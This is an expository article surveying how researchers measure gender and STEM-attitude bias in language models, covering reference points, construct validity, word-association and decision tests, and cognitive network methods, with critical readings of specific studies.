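# Measuring gender and subject-area bias in language model outputs, and whether the measures are valid

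## What counts as gender bias, subject-area bias and a valid measure

A language model is a computer program that learns statistical patterns from a very large body of text and uses them to write new text. People ask ChatGPT and similar chatbots, which run on such models, for study advice, reference letters and opinions on job applicants. The text that the models learn from contains many stereotypes, which are widely held beliefs that the members of a group share a trait, a role or an interest. It also contains many complaints about mathematics. Researchers have built many tests to measure how much of this the models reproduce. The scores are easy to obtain but harder to interpret, because researchers use "bias" to mean quite different things and few have checked that a test measures what is named in its title.

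### Three things that people call "STEM bias"

STEM is short for science, technology, engineering and mathematics. Someone who says a model has a STEM bias could mean that it links these fields with men, that it makes the fields sound unpleasant, or that it answers men and women differently when they want to study or work in STEM.

A gender-subject association is a tendency to link a field more strongly with one gender than another. *Probing Gender Bias in Multilingual LLMs* (2025) tested several models by prompting them in Persian and English to generate people's names for academic disciplines. In Persian, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash produced no female names for engineering and technology. A list of male names shows this kind of association, but it doesn't disparage engineering or give anyone worse advice.

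A negative subject attitude is an unfavourable portrayal of the field itself, with no gender involved. In *Cognitive network science reveals bias in GPT-3, ChatGPT, and GPT-4*, Abramski, Citraro and colleagues (2023) asked the three models for three words that come to mind at a cue such as "math", each with a rating from 1 (very negative) to 5 (very positive). The invented answer "difficult, 2; boring, 1; numbers, 3" would show a negative attitude without mentioning a man or a woman. The models' answers were negative overall about mathematics and STEM, and most negative about mathematics. GPT-4 was less negative than the older models and than 159 high-school students.

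Unequal treatment means giving different answers to a man and a woman who seek the same course or job. *Where Should I Study?* (2025) reports that Llama and Gemma, two families of openly available models, steered male profiles towards engineering and female profiles towards social policy. Female profiles still got many social-policy suggestions when the prompt stressed a strong engineering background.

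In that last case, an association seems to have affected treatment, but either can occur without the other. The course recommender in *From Interests to Insights* (2024) suggested a highly technical mathematics course more often to women, and a more conceptual course on artificial intelligence more often to men. A link between men and mathematics can't explain that. The researchers suspect that the system was just reacting to small changes in the prompt. Conversely, a model could make every physicist in its stories a man and still recommend the same reading list to Anna and Adam.

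People group subject-area bias with gender bias because the two may be linked. Abramski and colleagues point out that anxiety about mathematics is more common among women and girls, so a model that makes the subject sound frightening might widen the gender gap in STEM without mentioning gender. Testing this hypothesis about readers requires experiments on people.

### Every score assumes a zero point

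To call an output biased, one needs some idea of what an unbiased output would be. Bommasani and Liang (2022), in *Trustworthy Social Bias Measurement*, build this into their definition: social bias is the divergence of the associations one observes from a set of reference associations, and the researcher has to state the reference. In symbols,

$$\text{bias}(T, G_1, \dots, G_k;\, p_0) = D(p, p_0)$$

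Here $T$ is a target concept such as "engineer" and $G_1$ to $G_k$ are social groups. The researcher measures how strongly the model links $T$ with each group, divides by the total to get shares $p$ that add up to one, and computes the distance $D$ between $p$ and the reference shares $p_0$. By default, the distance is the sum of the absolute differences. With two groups and a reference of one half each, the formula reduces (up to scaling) to the older method, which subtracts one association from the other.

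An invented model makes 80% of the engineers in its stories male, so $p = (0.8, 0.2)$. All the references below are also invented.

| Zero point | Reference | Distance | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal representation | Half of the engineers are men | 0.6 | Far too many men |
| Workforce statistics | 85% of the country's engineers are men | 0.1 | Slightly too few men |
| Human responses | People who write the same stories make 80% of the engineers men | 0 | No bias |
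| Equal treatment | A man and a woman with the same request get the same answer | None | The 80% figure can't settle it |

Testing for equal treatment requires a different experiment, with pairs of requests that differ only in the person's gender. A model can pass this test and still produce skewed results. In *Contaminated Collaboration* (2026), a model with a neutral prompt wrote career essays about male and female subjects. It gave stereotypically male occupations to 67.5% of the men and the same share of the women, and stereotypically female occupations hardly appeared. The model treated men and women equally on male-typed jobs, but the paper classes the result as a bias, a male default that the model applies to everybody.

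A model can also treat men and women equally on average but not in individual cases. Prabhune, Padmanabhan and Dutta (2025), in *Do LLMs have a Gender (Entropy) Bias?*, collected about 870 questions from forums such as Reddit and Quora, added the asker's gender, and compared how much information the answers contained. They found no significant difference across categories such as education or jobs. On most individual questions they found substantial differences, some favouring men and some favouring women, which often cancelled out. Chatbots often word their answers differently each time, so a gap between the answers given to a man and a woman is evidence of bias only if it is larger than the gap between two answers to the identical question.

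Goldfarb-Tarrant, Ungless and colleagues (2023) argue in *This Prompt is Measuring &lt;MASK&gt;* that equal outputs can have unequal effects, because people tend to remember whatever confirms a stereotype they already hold. If so, the same discouraging sentence about mathematics could discourage a girl more than a boy, and equal treatment may not be the right ideal.

Bias measured against workforce statistics depends on the country, year and population chosen. *Probing Gender Bias in Multilingual LLMs* cites UNESCO figures that put women at about 70% of engineering and STEM graduates in Iran. Against that reference, the invented model has 50 percentage points too many men, whereas in the table it had slightly too few. The UNESCO figures cover graduates, not working engineers, so the choice of population matters too. An average over occupations can also hide opposite biases in individual ones.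 *Generating the Modal Worker* (2025) compared the fictional workers that four models generated for 41 occupations with US labour statistics. On average the models produced modestly too many women, but they exaggerated the share of men among truck drivers, construction workers and electricians.

Human responses suit the narrower question of whether a model goes beyond what people already believe. A score of zero then means that the model reproduces people's stereotypes, which few people would call fair. *More Women, Same Stereotypes* (Chen, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) used two baselines. Ten models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, wrote story openings about 106 occupations, and the study compared the share of male characters with US labour statistics and with people's ratings of how male each job seems. All ten models wrote fewer men than either baseline. But when the jobs were ranked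 from most to least male, every model's ranking was closer to the human ratings than to the labour statistics, so the models had written more women overall while largely keeping the stereotyped order of jobs.

Tests of subject attitude also need a zero point. Abramski and colleagues count any departure from a neutral view of mathematics as bias, which is debatable, since "difficult" may be a fair description. They also define "neutral" relative to each model, labelling a word negative if its ratings fell significantly below the pool of all that model's ratings. Mathematics could therefore be labelled negative with a rating above the midpoint of the scale if the model rated everything else very positively.

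### Harm, and where a test looks for it

In *Language (Technology) is Power*, Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues (2020) distinguish allocational from representational harm, as is now standard in the field. Allocational harm arises when a system unfairly distributes opportunities or resources, such as jobs, credit, university places or, for chatbots, useful advice. Representational harm arises when a system portrays a group less favourably than others, demeans it or ignores its existence.

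Dev, Sheng and colleagues (2021), in *On Measures of Biases and Harms in NLP* (natural language processing), use a finer list of harms: stereotyping, disparagement, dehumanisation, erasure and poor quality of service. Erasure is relevant to the workforce zero point. Dev and colleagues note that the United States has fewer female surgeons than male ones, but they want a model's output to keep the women visible whatever their number. Poor quality of service includes advice that fits one group worse than another. In *Where Should I Study?*, the male profiles got programmes closer to their stated interests than the female profiles did, which becomes an allocational harm when a student applies to the wrong programme as a result. A negative attitude to mathematics fits none of the five categories because it portrays no group, and the case for calling it harmful depends entirely on how readers react.

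An association measure records how strongly a model links two concepts outside any practical task, for instance by asking which words go with "physics". A task measure records how the output differs by gender in work people might give the model, such as writing a reference or choosing a candidate. Dev and colleagues make a similar distinction between intrinsic measures, which are based on the numerical representations of words inside a model, and extrinsic measures, which are based on the model's decisions in a task. Association measures are quick and inexpensive to run, but using them as evidence of allocational harm requires assuming that the associations carry over into decisions.

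### Reliability and validity

Nobody can observe a model's gender bias directly, so *Undesirable Biases in NLP* (van der Wal, Bachmann and colleagues, 2022) treats it as psychologists treat intelligence. Both are constructs, unobservable things that a score is supposed to measure. An IQ test is an operationalisation of intelligence, an observable but imperfect stand-in. Similarly, a model with twice the score on a bias test need not be twice as biased, and a test may separate extremely biased models from badly biased ones but be poor at telling moderately biased ones apart.

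Reliability is the degree to which a measure gives the same result when the thing it measures has not changed. *Measurement and Fairness* (2019) gives the example of a respected New York teacher who scored 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next on a statistical model of teacher effectiveness. Hardly anyone's teaching changes that much in a year. With language models, the worry is that the score changes when someone rewords the question, swaps some test items, or retrains the same model from a different random starting point.

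A perfectly repeatable score can still measure the wrong thing. *BiAxisBias* (2026) says that construct validity concerns how a score is interpreted, and that repeatability alone doesn't establish it. *Measurement and Fairness* treats validity as a matter of degree, which researchers support with several kinds of evidence.

A measure has content validity if it matches the concept it is meant to measure. Bommasani and Liang found that an earlier measure lacked content validity. For a word such as "scientist", it added the similarity with "man" to the similarity with "woman", but bias lies in the difference between them.

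Convergent validity is agreement between different measures of the same construct. It is a limited check, because two measures can agree when both contain the same mistake, and there is no accepted standard of bias against which to compare a new one. Disagreement is more informative, and van der Wal and colleagues cite several studies in which measures intended to measure the same bias did not agree.

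Discriminant validity, which van der Wal and colleagues call divergent validity, requires that a measure agree less with measures of other constructs than with other measures of the same construct. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) quotes an item from BBQ, a widely used set of bias questions, in which Maria and John often go to the gym together and the model has to say who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A model that answers "John" may be relying on a stereotype, or it may just reason badly. Desai and colleagues found that accuracy on BBQ agrees more closely with scores on reasoning tests than with scores on other bias tests. Van der Wal and colleagues also warn that a small model that doesn't understand the question may answer at random and look unbiased because its answers show no difference between men and women.

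Predictive validity is how well a score forecasts the behaviour or outcome that matters, so it depends on which outcome the researcher picks. Bommasani and Liang picked employment. They checked whether associations between gender and 104 occupations in word vectors (lists of numbers that stand for words) followed US labour statistics, and found a moderate correlation for recent data. This is evidence that the measure picks up something real about society, but it is poor evidence about how a model would treat an applicant. Also, if workforce statistics are taken as the zero point for bias, associations that match them perfectly would count as unbiased.

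A score on a measure taken from psychology may also not mean the same thing for a model as it does for a person. *Math anxiety and associative knowledge structure are entwined in psychology students* (2025) found that students with more anxiety about mathematics framed the word "math" more negatively. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o showed no such correspondence. A negative answer about "math" is therefore some evidence of anxiety in a student, but in those models it was evidence of little beyond the words they produce.

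### The case against "bias" as researchers use it

Blodgett and colleagues read 146 papers from before May 2020 on bias in language technology to find out what the researchers thought they were measuring. They found only vague motives or none in 16% of the papers, and 32% expressed no apparent ethical concern, often treating bias as a matter of system performance. Even papers with a clear motive often did not specify which behaviour was harmful, in what way and to whom. While 21% of the papers invoked allocational harm, only four of the 146 proposed a way to measure or reduce it. Papers that invoked it typically cited a stereotype in a model's word vectors and speculated about its effect on the sorting of job applications.

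Blodgett and colleagues drew three recommendations from this. Researchers should ground their work in scholarship on language and social hierarchy, and treat representational harm as serious in itself instead of justifying their concern by its hypothetical effects on hiring decisions. They should state why a behaviour is harmful and to whom. They should also engage with the lives of the people the systems affect.

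Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues examined 90 bias tests that use prompts or sentence templates. They could not tell which bias the test was about in 11% of them, or what a good model would do in 22%. They use occupations to illustrate the second problem. One researcher may want a model to reflect the real share of women in each job without exaggeration, while another may want it to make no link between gender and job at all. Most papers build this choice into the test without stating it.

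Some critics conclude that researchers should drop "bias" and measure specific harms. van der Wal and colleagues disagree. First, they argue that psychologists have made progress on intelligence without an agreed definition, which works as long as each researcher states their assumptions. Second, people use the same model in many applications, so harm found in one is weak evidence about harm in another, whereas a sound measure of the underlying tendency would at least help researchers decide where to look. This second argument works only if such a general tendency exists. Desai and colleagues doubt that "gender bias" is a single coherent thing, and the three meanings of STEM bias raise the same doubt on a smaller scale.

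What van der Wal and colleagues offer in practice is a list of questions for anyone who builds a bias measure. In condensed form, and roughly in the order in which they come up:

- Which harms should the score predict, in which tasks, and for which language and culture?
- What would an ideal score be, what counts as "low", and who decides?
- Does a reliable and valid measure for this purpose already exist?
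- What parts does the construct have, and which other constructs should or should not go with it?
- When a method comes from tests on people, what takes the place of the person: the bare model, or the finished application?
- Do other wordings give a similar score, do human raters agree, and do the single items point the same way as the total?
- Does the score hold when one retrains the model from another random start, or measures it at neighbouring points late in training?
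- If someone trains a model to be more biased, does its score go up?
- Does the score correlate with the harm and with other measures of the same construct, and how much of that is due to a shared method?
- Does the test cover every relevant part of the construct and leave out everything else?
- Which interpretation of the score did these checks support, and what should nobody use it for?

Not every question suits every test. Outsiders, for example, can't retrain a commercial chatbot or be sure that the model behind it stays the same from month to month. Van der Wal and colleagues don't require confident answers. They would accept a researcher's admission that a choice seemed unimportant and that they took the easier option. Dev and colleagues ask, among other things, whether a measure could ever show that a model has no bias. They also warn that a well-documented measure can still be invalid,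 and that the documentation may make it look sounder than it is.

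## Tests that ask a model to pair words with genders

The simplest association measures give a model a list of words and record which gender it pairs with each one. They are based on the Implicit Association Test (IAT), which the psychologists Greenwald, McGhee and Schwartz published in 1998 to study associations that people would not admit to or might not know they had.

### The human test, and whether it predicts behaviour

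In the gender-science version of the IAT, words appear one at a time, and the participant sorts them as quickly as possible by pressing one of two keys. In one round, the left key is for male words and science words, and the right key is for female words and arts words. In another round, science and arts swap keys, so "physics" shares a key with "aunt". Someone who links science with men tends to sort faster when male words and science words share a key. The score is the difference between the average response times in the two rounds, divided by the standard deviation of that person's times.

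Few psychologists doubt that these time differences exist, but they disagree about whether the differences predict discrimination. Greenwald and colleagues (2009) pooled 184 samples and found an average correlation of 0.27 between IAT scores and behaviour, judgements or bodily reactions. Oswald, Mitchell and colleagues (2013) reanalysed the studies on race and ethnicity, found correlations of only about 0.15, and concluded that the IAT predicted these outcomes no better than simple questionnaires. Kurdi and colleagues (2019) covered 217 research reports and found an average correlation of about 0.1, but results varied greatly between studies. They suggested asking under what conditions the test predicts behaviour, instead of whether it does.

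Defenders of the IAT reply that the effects of a weak correlation add up across many people and decisions. That may be right, but a correlation of 0.1 accounts for 1% of the variation in behaviour, so an employer can learn almost nothing from the score about how an individual manager will behave. Scores are also unstable, correlating at about 0.5 when people take the test twice.

### From reaction times to word vectors

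A language model has no reaction time of the relevant kind, so a test for models must measure something else. In *Semantics Derived Automatically from Language Corpora Contain Human-like Biases*, Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2017) used distances between word vectors. A word vector is a list of numbers that a program computes from a large body of text, and words that appear in similar contexts get similar vectors. The study used GloVe, a set of vectors that other researchers had computed from about 840 billion words of web text.

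The similarity of two vectors is the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(\mathbf{w}, \mathbf{a}) = \frac{\mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{a}}{\lVert \mathbf{w} \rVert \, \lVert \mathbf{a} \rVert}$$

It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT; "embedding" is another name for a word vector) starts with a set $A$ of male words, such as "brother" and "he", and a set $B$ of female words, such as "sister" and "she". For any other word $w$ it takes the average similarity to the male words minus the average similarity to the female words:

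$$s(w) = \underset{a \in A}{\text{mean}} \cos(\mathbf{w}, \mathbf{a}) - \underset{b \in B}{\text{mean}} \cos(\mathbf{w}, \mathbf{b})$$

A positive $s$ means that the word lies closer to the male words. The effect size then compares a set $X$ of, say, mathematics words with a set $Y$ of arts words:

$$d = \frac{\underset{x \in X}{\text{mean}}\; s(x) - \underset{y \in Y}{\text{mean}}\; s(y)}{\underset{w \in X \cup Y}{\text{SD}}\; s(w)}$$

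Caliskan and colleagues got an effect size of 1.06, out of a maximum of 2, when they compared eight mathematics words (such as "algebra", "equations" and "numbers") with eight arts words (such as "poetry", "dance" and "sculpture"). They got 1.24 when they compared eight science words (such as "physics", "NASA" and "Einstein") with a similar arts list. To check that this was not luck, they reshuffled the sixteen words into two groups of eight and counted how often a random split separated the genders as strongly. For mathematics, about 2% of random splits did.

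In earlier IAT studies of people, the effect sizes were 0.82 for mathematics and 1.47 for science. Caliskan and colleagues warn against comparing these numbers with the ones from the word vectors, because the human figures describe variation among people, while theirs describe variation among words.

The effect size $d$ divides by the spread of the scores, so it measures how cleanly the two lists separate, regardless of how far apart they are. If every mathematics word had $s = 0.01$ and every arts word $s = -0.01$, the gap would be only 0.02, but $d$ would be 2.

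The WEAT also needs word vectors, and companies don't release their chatbots' vectors. Even if they did, these would leave out much of what happens between a word's internal representation and the model's answer, including the effects of later training that teaches the model to avoid offensive answers.

### The test for chatbots, step by step

Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations* by putting the word lists into an ordinary prompt. They called the measure "LLM Implicit Bias" in their 2024 preprint, *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models*, and renamed it the LLM Word Association Test in the published version. The more modest name suits it better because the model answers explicitly, writing "boy" or "girl" next to each word.

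For the gender-science test, the researcher picks a male and a female term, such as "boy" and "girl" or "uncle" and "aunt". The prompt lists seven science words and seven arts and humanities words in random order and tells the model to write one of the two terms after each. The score is

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{science words given to the male term}}{7} + \frac{\text{arts words given to the female term}}{7} - 1$$

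If a model assigns six of the seven science words to "boy" and five of the seven arts words to "girl", the score is 6/7 + 5/7 − 1 = 0.57. A perfectly stereotyped answer scores 1, a perfectly reversed one scores −1, and random assignment averages 0.

A model that wrote "boy" after all fourteen words would also score 0, because 7/7 + 0/7 − 1 = 0, so a score of 0 doesn't mean that the model treats the genders alike. The test measures whether the model pairs "boy" with science more often than with the arts, and it can't detect a general male default like the one *Contaminated Collaboration* found in career essays.

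The formula above follows the worked example that Bai and colleagues give, which differs from the formula they print. The printed formula divides by the number of words each *gender term* received, so it gives 0.58 instead of 0.57 in the case above and is undefined when one term receives every word. The two versions agree whenever both terms receive seven words, so the difference matters mostly for lopsided answers.

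A bigger problem is that the model has to choose one gender for each word, which can exaggerate a weak tendency. Suppose a model is 51% likely to write "boy" after any science word and 51% likely to write "girl" after any arts word. If its settings make it always write the more likely word, it scores 1, the same as a model for which both figures are 99%. If it draws its answers at random in proportion to those probabilities, it scores 0.02 on average. Bai and colleagues used the default settings, which normally leave some randomness in the answers, and in one analysis of GPT-4 they found that removing the randomness made no difference to their results. Putting all the words in one list can also exaggerate a weak tendency, because a model that has just written "physics – boy, astronomy – boy" may continue the pattern.

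The list also looks like a sorting puzzle, with two obvious groups of subjects and two labels. A person who thinks that girls are just as suited to physics as boys might still guess which sorting the questioner had in mind. A high score therefore shows at least that the model can reproduce the stereotype. Similarly, Bai and colleagues don't necessarily want a model to score zero, because such a model might be unable to recognise a stereotype.

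### What eight models answered

Bai and colleagues took 21 stereotypes from existing human IATs: nine about race, four about gender (science, career, power and sexual orientation), three about religion and five about health (including age). Between March and May 2024 they ran the tests on eight models, using about 33,600 different prompts. On average the models showed 19 of the 21 stereotypes. Associations with race were the strongest, and associations between gender and science, career and power were moderate.

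Bai and colleagues chose GPT-4 as the main case because it looked nearly unbiased on older tests. On BBQ, the question set with Maria and John at the gym, it correctly answered that there was not enough information 98% of the time. When given 70 yes-or-no decisions, it said yes to 90.3% of women and 89.5% of men. Bai and colleagues compare GPT-4 to people who hold egalitarian beliefs but still show a bias on the IAT. The available answers explain part of the contrast between its results on BBQ and on the word test. BBQ accepts "can't be determined" and the word test does not, so a model that gives that answer whenever it can will look unbiased on BBQ and may still look biased on the word test.

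The table shows the gender-science scores on the word test and the results of a matching decision test, described in the next part. "B" stands for billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model. An asterisk marks a result whose 95% interval includes the unbiased value (0 for words, 50% for decisions).

| Model | Word test, science score | Decision test, stereotyped choices |
|---|---|---|
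| GPT-4 | 0.68 | 76% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.59 | 70% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 0.55 | 70% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.28 | 84% |
| Llama 2 Chat 70B | 0.22 | 68% |
| Llama 2 Chat 13B | 0.07* | 70% |
| Llama 2 Chat 7B | 0.03* | 52%* |
| Alpaca 7B | 0.01* | 43%* |

Bai and colleagues write in the main text of *Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models Still Form Biased Associations* that the boy-science stereotype appeared in all eight models without exception. The supplement doesn't support this for the wording in the table, where three of the eight intervals include zero. With a second wording, the same three models scored clearly above zero and GPT-3.5 Turbo no longer did. A fairer summary is that the larger models showed the stereotype consistently and the smaller ones showed it under some wordings.

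The pattern by model size is hard to interpret because larger models may have learned the stereotype more thoroughly, or may just be better at distinguishing the two kinds of subject in the list. Van der Wal and colleagues warned that a weak model that answers more or less at random looks unbiased.

Bai and colleagues print one of GPT-4's answers in full, and it shows how much a single score can leave out. The model gave "boy" to physics, astronomy, engineering, mathematics and geology, and "girl" to biology and chemistry. It gave "girl" to five of the seven arts and humanities words and "boy" to the other two, philosophy and history. The score is 5/7 + 5/7 − 1 = 0.43. (Bai and colleagues write that GPT-4 was "250% more likely" to link science with boys, but five words against two is two and a half times as many, or 150% more.) In another printed answer, which used "son" and "daughter", the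 model gave all seven sciences to the son and all seven other subjects to the daughter, for a score of 1. The gender paired with biology therefore changed between the two answers. A sound estimate needs many runs with many gender terms, which is why each score in the table averages 50 runs.

All eight models are now old. Bai and colleagues repeated the word test on GPT-4o, which is also old now, when it came out in May 2024 and saw very little improvement. Newer models often reason at length before they answer, and the later section on wording, setting and reasoning mode covers how this may affect such scores.

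### From words to decisions

Associations matter more if they carry over into what a model recommends, so Bai and colleagues wrote a decision task for each of the 21 stereotypes. In the science task, the model first writes short profiles of two family members, such as an uncle and a daughter. It then suggests which of them should take an online class in a science subject and which should take one in the humanities. The score is the percentage of answers that assign science to the man and the humanities to the woman, with 50% as the unbiased value. The average score across the eight models was 67%.

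In one answer, the model recommends physics to the uncle "owing to his good mathematical skills" and history to the daughter because of her interest in literature. The model had invented both traits in the profiles it wrote a few lines earlier, and its advice is sensible given those profiles. In this case, the stereotype entered when the model invented the people, before it gave any advice. A real applicant supplies her own interests, so the result is better evidence of how models write characters than of how they treat applicants. The pairs are also loosely matched, since an uncle and a daughter differ in age as well as gender, as do many of the other possible pairs from the list of family terms.

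The table allows a rough check of whether word scores predict decisions. The two columns correlate at about 0.6, but with only eight models, a correlation of that size can easily arise by chance. Some models also don't fit the trend. GPT-3.5 Turbo had less than half of GPT-4's word score but made the most stereotyped decisions of all. Llama 2 Chat 13B had a word score near zero but made as many stereotyped decisions as Claude 3 Sonnet.

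Bai and colleagues did a different analysis, on GPT-4 alone. They put both tasks into a single prompt, so that each word list came with a decision, and collected 617 such pairs across the stereotypes. They then fitted a logistic regression, which estimates how the odds of a stereotyped decision change with the word score:

$$\ln \frac{P}{1 - P} = 0.457 + 0.986 \times \text{score}$$

Here $P$ is the probability of a stereotyped decision. Raising the word score by one point multiplies the odds by $e^{0.986} \approx 2.68$, so the predicted probability is 61% at a score of 0 and 81% at a score of 1. The relationship is statistically clear but weak. A standard measure of fit, which is 0 if the word score doesn't help predict decisions and close to 1 if it determines every decision, was 0.097. Scores based on word vectors fit much worse, at 0.015, but those vectors came from separate OpenAI models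 because GPT-4's own were not available.

There are two reasons to expect a weaker link in ordinary use. The first is that both answers came from the same conversation. Bai and colleagues wanted something like individual differences among people, so they treated each conversation as an individual. But while a person's results on two tests are linked by the same mind, two answers in one conversation are also linked by a shared text. When GPT-4 picks who should study physics, the words "physics – son" may already be in the conversation, and language models tend to continue in line with earlier text. Some of the correlation could therefore come from the model staying consistent with its earlier answer. Running the word test and the decision in separate conversations would remove this effect.

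The other reason is that the regression pools all the stereotypes and uses the word score as its only predictor. If some stereotypes are strong on both tasks and others weak on both, a correlation appears even when the word score doesn't predict the decisions *within* any one stereotype. Bai and colleagues report that the strength of the link varied between categories. The pooled figure of 2.68 is a poor guide for somebody interested in gender and science.

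The form of the decision also affected the bias. In the main task, the model assigns two people to two classes, one in science and one in humanities. Bai and colleagues chose this form because psychologists had found that comparisons bring out implicit bias more than separate judgements do. The bias shrank when they instead had GPT-4 answer yes or no about one person at a time. GPT-4 approved of female students studying science in 91% of cases and humanities in 100%. Across all the stereotypes, it approved least often of putting a member of the favoured group in the unfavourable role, such as having Ben lead the workshop on home life.

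The relative task is a reasonable model of a recruiter choosing between two candidates for one post. A girl who wonders whether to study physics is usually asking only about herself, so the yes-or-no result, which is also much more reassuring, is more relevant to her.

In *What to make of implicit biases in LLM output?*, a post on a statistics blog, Jessica (2024) argues that the size of an effect in studies of this sort depends on which prompts, training runs and models researchers sample, and that no standard exists for choosing them. She adds that with so many possible prompts, it isn't hard to find some that give a large effect. She thinks the study was worth doing, but wants to know how often tasks like these come up in practice, and how the model compares with the people who would otherwise do the work. Bai and colleagues concede that because their decision tasks mirror the word lists,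 the results may carry over less well to realistic settings.

*Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models* later reused the decision test in a study of medical settings that included ChatGPT-4o. In that study, 66.4% of valid decisions followed the stereotyped pattern. This is close to the earlier average, but it comes from the same forced comparison and so has the same weaknesses.

### Is mathematics male because it is abstract?

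All of these tests treat the link between men and science as specific to science. Guilbeault and Desikan (2026), in *The Male Abstraction Bias in Internet Culture and Large Language Models*, proposed that it may be part of a wider link between men and abstraction. They took about 103,000 English words and phrases that people had rated from 1 (abstract) to 5 (concrete), and measured the gender association of each in 12 language models. Their method resembles the WEAT. They subtracted the vector for "woman" from the vector for "man", averaged the difference with those from four similar pairs, and took the cosine between each term's vector and that average.

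More abstract terms had more masculine associations. The most feminine tenth of the terms had an average concreteness of 3.42, compared with 2.83 for the most masculine tenth. The pattern appeared in all 12 models, and smaller studies of nine other languages had similar results. Guilbeault and Desikan also sorted single words into 35 subject domains. In 33 of them, the most abstract third of the words had more masculine associations than the most concrete third.

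They also found the pattern in free associations, which are the words that people or models give when asked what a cue brings to mind. They used existing answers from people and from Llama 3, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral. Other researchers have turned these data into networks to measure gender stereotypes. Averaged over the 12 ways of scoring gender, the correlation between the concreteness of the cue and the maleness of the answers was −0.18 for people and between −0.14 and −0.22 for the models. The prompts didn't mention gender, and the models could answer with any words, so forced choice can't explain this result.

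Guilbeault and Desikan suggest that the stereotype of men as better at mathematics and science may be one expression of this general link. The idea is appealing because subjects like algebra are very abstract, but they don't test it directly, and their own results suggest that abstractness could explain only a small part of the stereotype. Across all terms, the correlation between maleness and concreteness averaged −0.17, so abstractness accounts for about 3% of the variation in gender association. For single words, the correlation was −0.09, which accounts for less than 1%. With other properties of the words held constant, a word that is one standard deviation more abstract is about 0.1 standard deviations more male. Even if mathematics words were two standard deviations more abstract than arts words, they would be only about 0.2 standard deviations more male, whereas Caliskan and colleagues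 found a gap of 1.06. The comparison is rough because the two studies calculate their standard deviations over different sets of words, but the shortfall is large.

Abstractness doesn't explain the subjects on the lists very well either. Philosophy, literature and "humanities" are abstract, while geology deals with rocks and engineering with bridges. If GPT-4 had sorted the subjects mainly by abstractness, it should have given geology and engineering to the girl and the humanities to the boy. It did the opposite, except that it gave the boy philosophy. Guilbeault and Desikan also found that the male association was strongest in verbs and adverbs. The names of school subjects are nouns, and nouns for events and states were abstract but not male-associated on average.

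It would not be difficult to test directly how much of the gap between the subjects abstractness explains. One could choose mathematics and arts words with equal concreteness ratings, say "theorem" and "metaphor", and run the WEAT or the chatbot test again. If the gap shrank, the reduction would be the share that abstractness explains. The published lists were not matched for concreteness, so their scores may mix a stereotype about mathematics with a weaker one about abstract things in general.

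## Networks of what models associate with mathematics and science

Free association avoids the forced choice between "boy" and "girl". It can also reveal attitudes toward a subject, since the words associated with "math" may show how it is viewed even if none of them relates to gender. Researchers measure these attitudes with forma mentis networks ("forma mentis" is Latin for "mindset"). The nodes are concepts, the links are associations, and each node is labeled with its valence, which is how positive or negative people or models rate it. The method was designed for people, and several doubts about the results for language models come from the changes researchers made to adapt it.

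### Students and researchers in 2019

Stella, de Nigris and colleagues (2019) introduced the method in *Forma mentis networks quantify crucial differences in STEM perception*. They tested 159 final-year students at three Italian high schools and 59 researchers, mainly doctoral students and postdocs who used quantitative tools to study complex systems. Each participant got 50 cue words. Ten were the same for everyone: mathematics, physics, chemistry, biology, system, complex, life, art, school and university. The other 40 were drawn at random from 390 words common on Wikipedia pages about science.

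The procedure has five steps:

1. The participant reads a cue and types the first three words that come to mind. For "mathematics", an answer might be "numbers", "exam", "boring".
2. After a short break, the participant rates each cue and each of their own answers from 1 (very negative) to 5 (very positive).
3. The researchers link each cue to its three answers, but don't link the answers to each other. A word that several people give, or that comes up for several cues, is a single node, and this joins the separate stars of words into one network for the whole group.
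4. They compare the ratings of each word with the ratings of all the other words, using a Kruskal–Wallis test, which checks whether one set of numbers tends to rank lower or higher than another. A word with significantly lower ratings gets the label "negative", one with significantly higher ratings gets "positive", and the rest are "neutral".
5. To characterise a concept, they count the labels in its semantic frame, which consists of all the words with a direct link to it. The most frequent label becomes the label of the frame (the paper calls it the "valence aura").

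The last step is the main reason to build a network instead of only asking people to rate "mathematics". If people rate "exam" as neutral but link it to "fear", "failure" and "stress", the word has a negative frame that the rating alone would not show.

The students' labels for "mathematics" and "physics" were negative, and so were the frames around both words. Almost 43% of the words around "mathematics" were negative, including many ordinary mathematical tools such as "theorem", "derivative" and "algorithm". "Biology" and "university" were positive. "Science" was also positive. It was never a cue but often came up as an answer, and the only negative words in its frame were "mathematics" and "physics". The researchers rated almost all of the ten shared cues positively and surrounded them with positive words.

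This contrast is weak evidence of how school affects people's attitudes, because someone who hates mathematics is unlikely to become a complexity scientist. The two groups also differed in age, and the students worked in Italian while the researchers worked in English.

Stella and colleagues go further and read a negative frame as a sign of anxiety. Because anxiety combines negative feeling with high arousal, they used published ratings of how arousing each word is. Among the students' negative words, those in a negative frame were more arousing than negative words in general. But the p-value was 0.098, just under the study's threshold of 0.1 and well above the usual 0.05, and there was no such difference in the researchers' network. Nobody had measured the 159 students' anxiety, so the 2019 data couldn't show whether anxious students had more negative frames.

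The ratings themselves have better support. They correlated at 0.51 with published Italian ratings of the same words, which covered only 491 of the 4,483 words in the students' network. Words also tended to link to words of similar valence. The correlation between a word's label and the average label of its neighbours was 0.39 for the students, and 0.05 when the researchers kept the words but shuffled the links. A frame is therefore partly predictable from the word at its centre, but far from completely.

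### Networks from running text

A second kind of forma mentis network, called textual, is built from a text and needs no participants. Gariboldi, Franchino and colleagues (2026) explain in *Cognitive networks reconstruct mindsets about STEM subjects and educational contexts* that a program links words that depend on each other grammatically or occur near each other, and takes their valence from dictionaries of rated words. Researchers call the networks built from association tasks behavioural.

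In 2020 Massimo Stella, who also led the 2019 study, applied the textual version to about 10,000 tweets about the gender gap in STEM. The words around "gender" and "gap" were mostly positive, and many tweets celebrated successful women in science. But the words around "woman" also included terms related to sexual harassment. In 2026 researchers applied network methods to language models' writing about societal issues such as global warming and health misinformation. All the models they tested had a strong positivity bias, which may make these issues seem less serious than they are.

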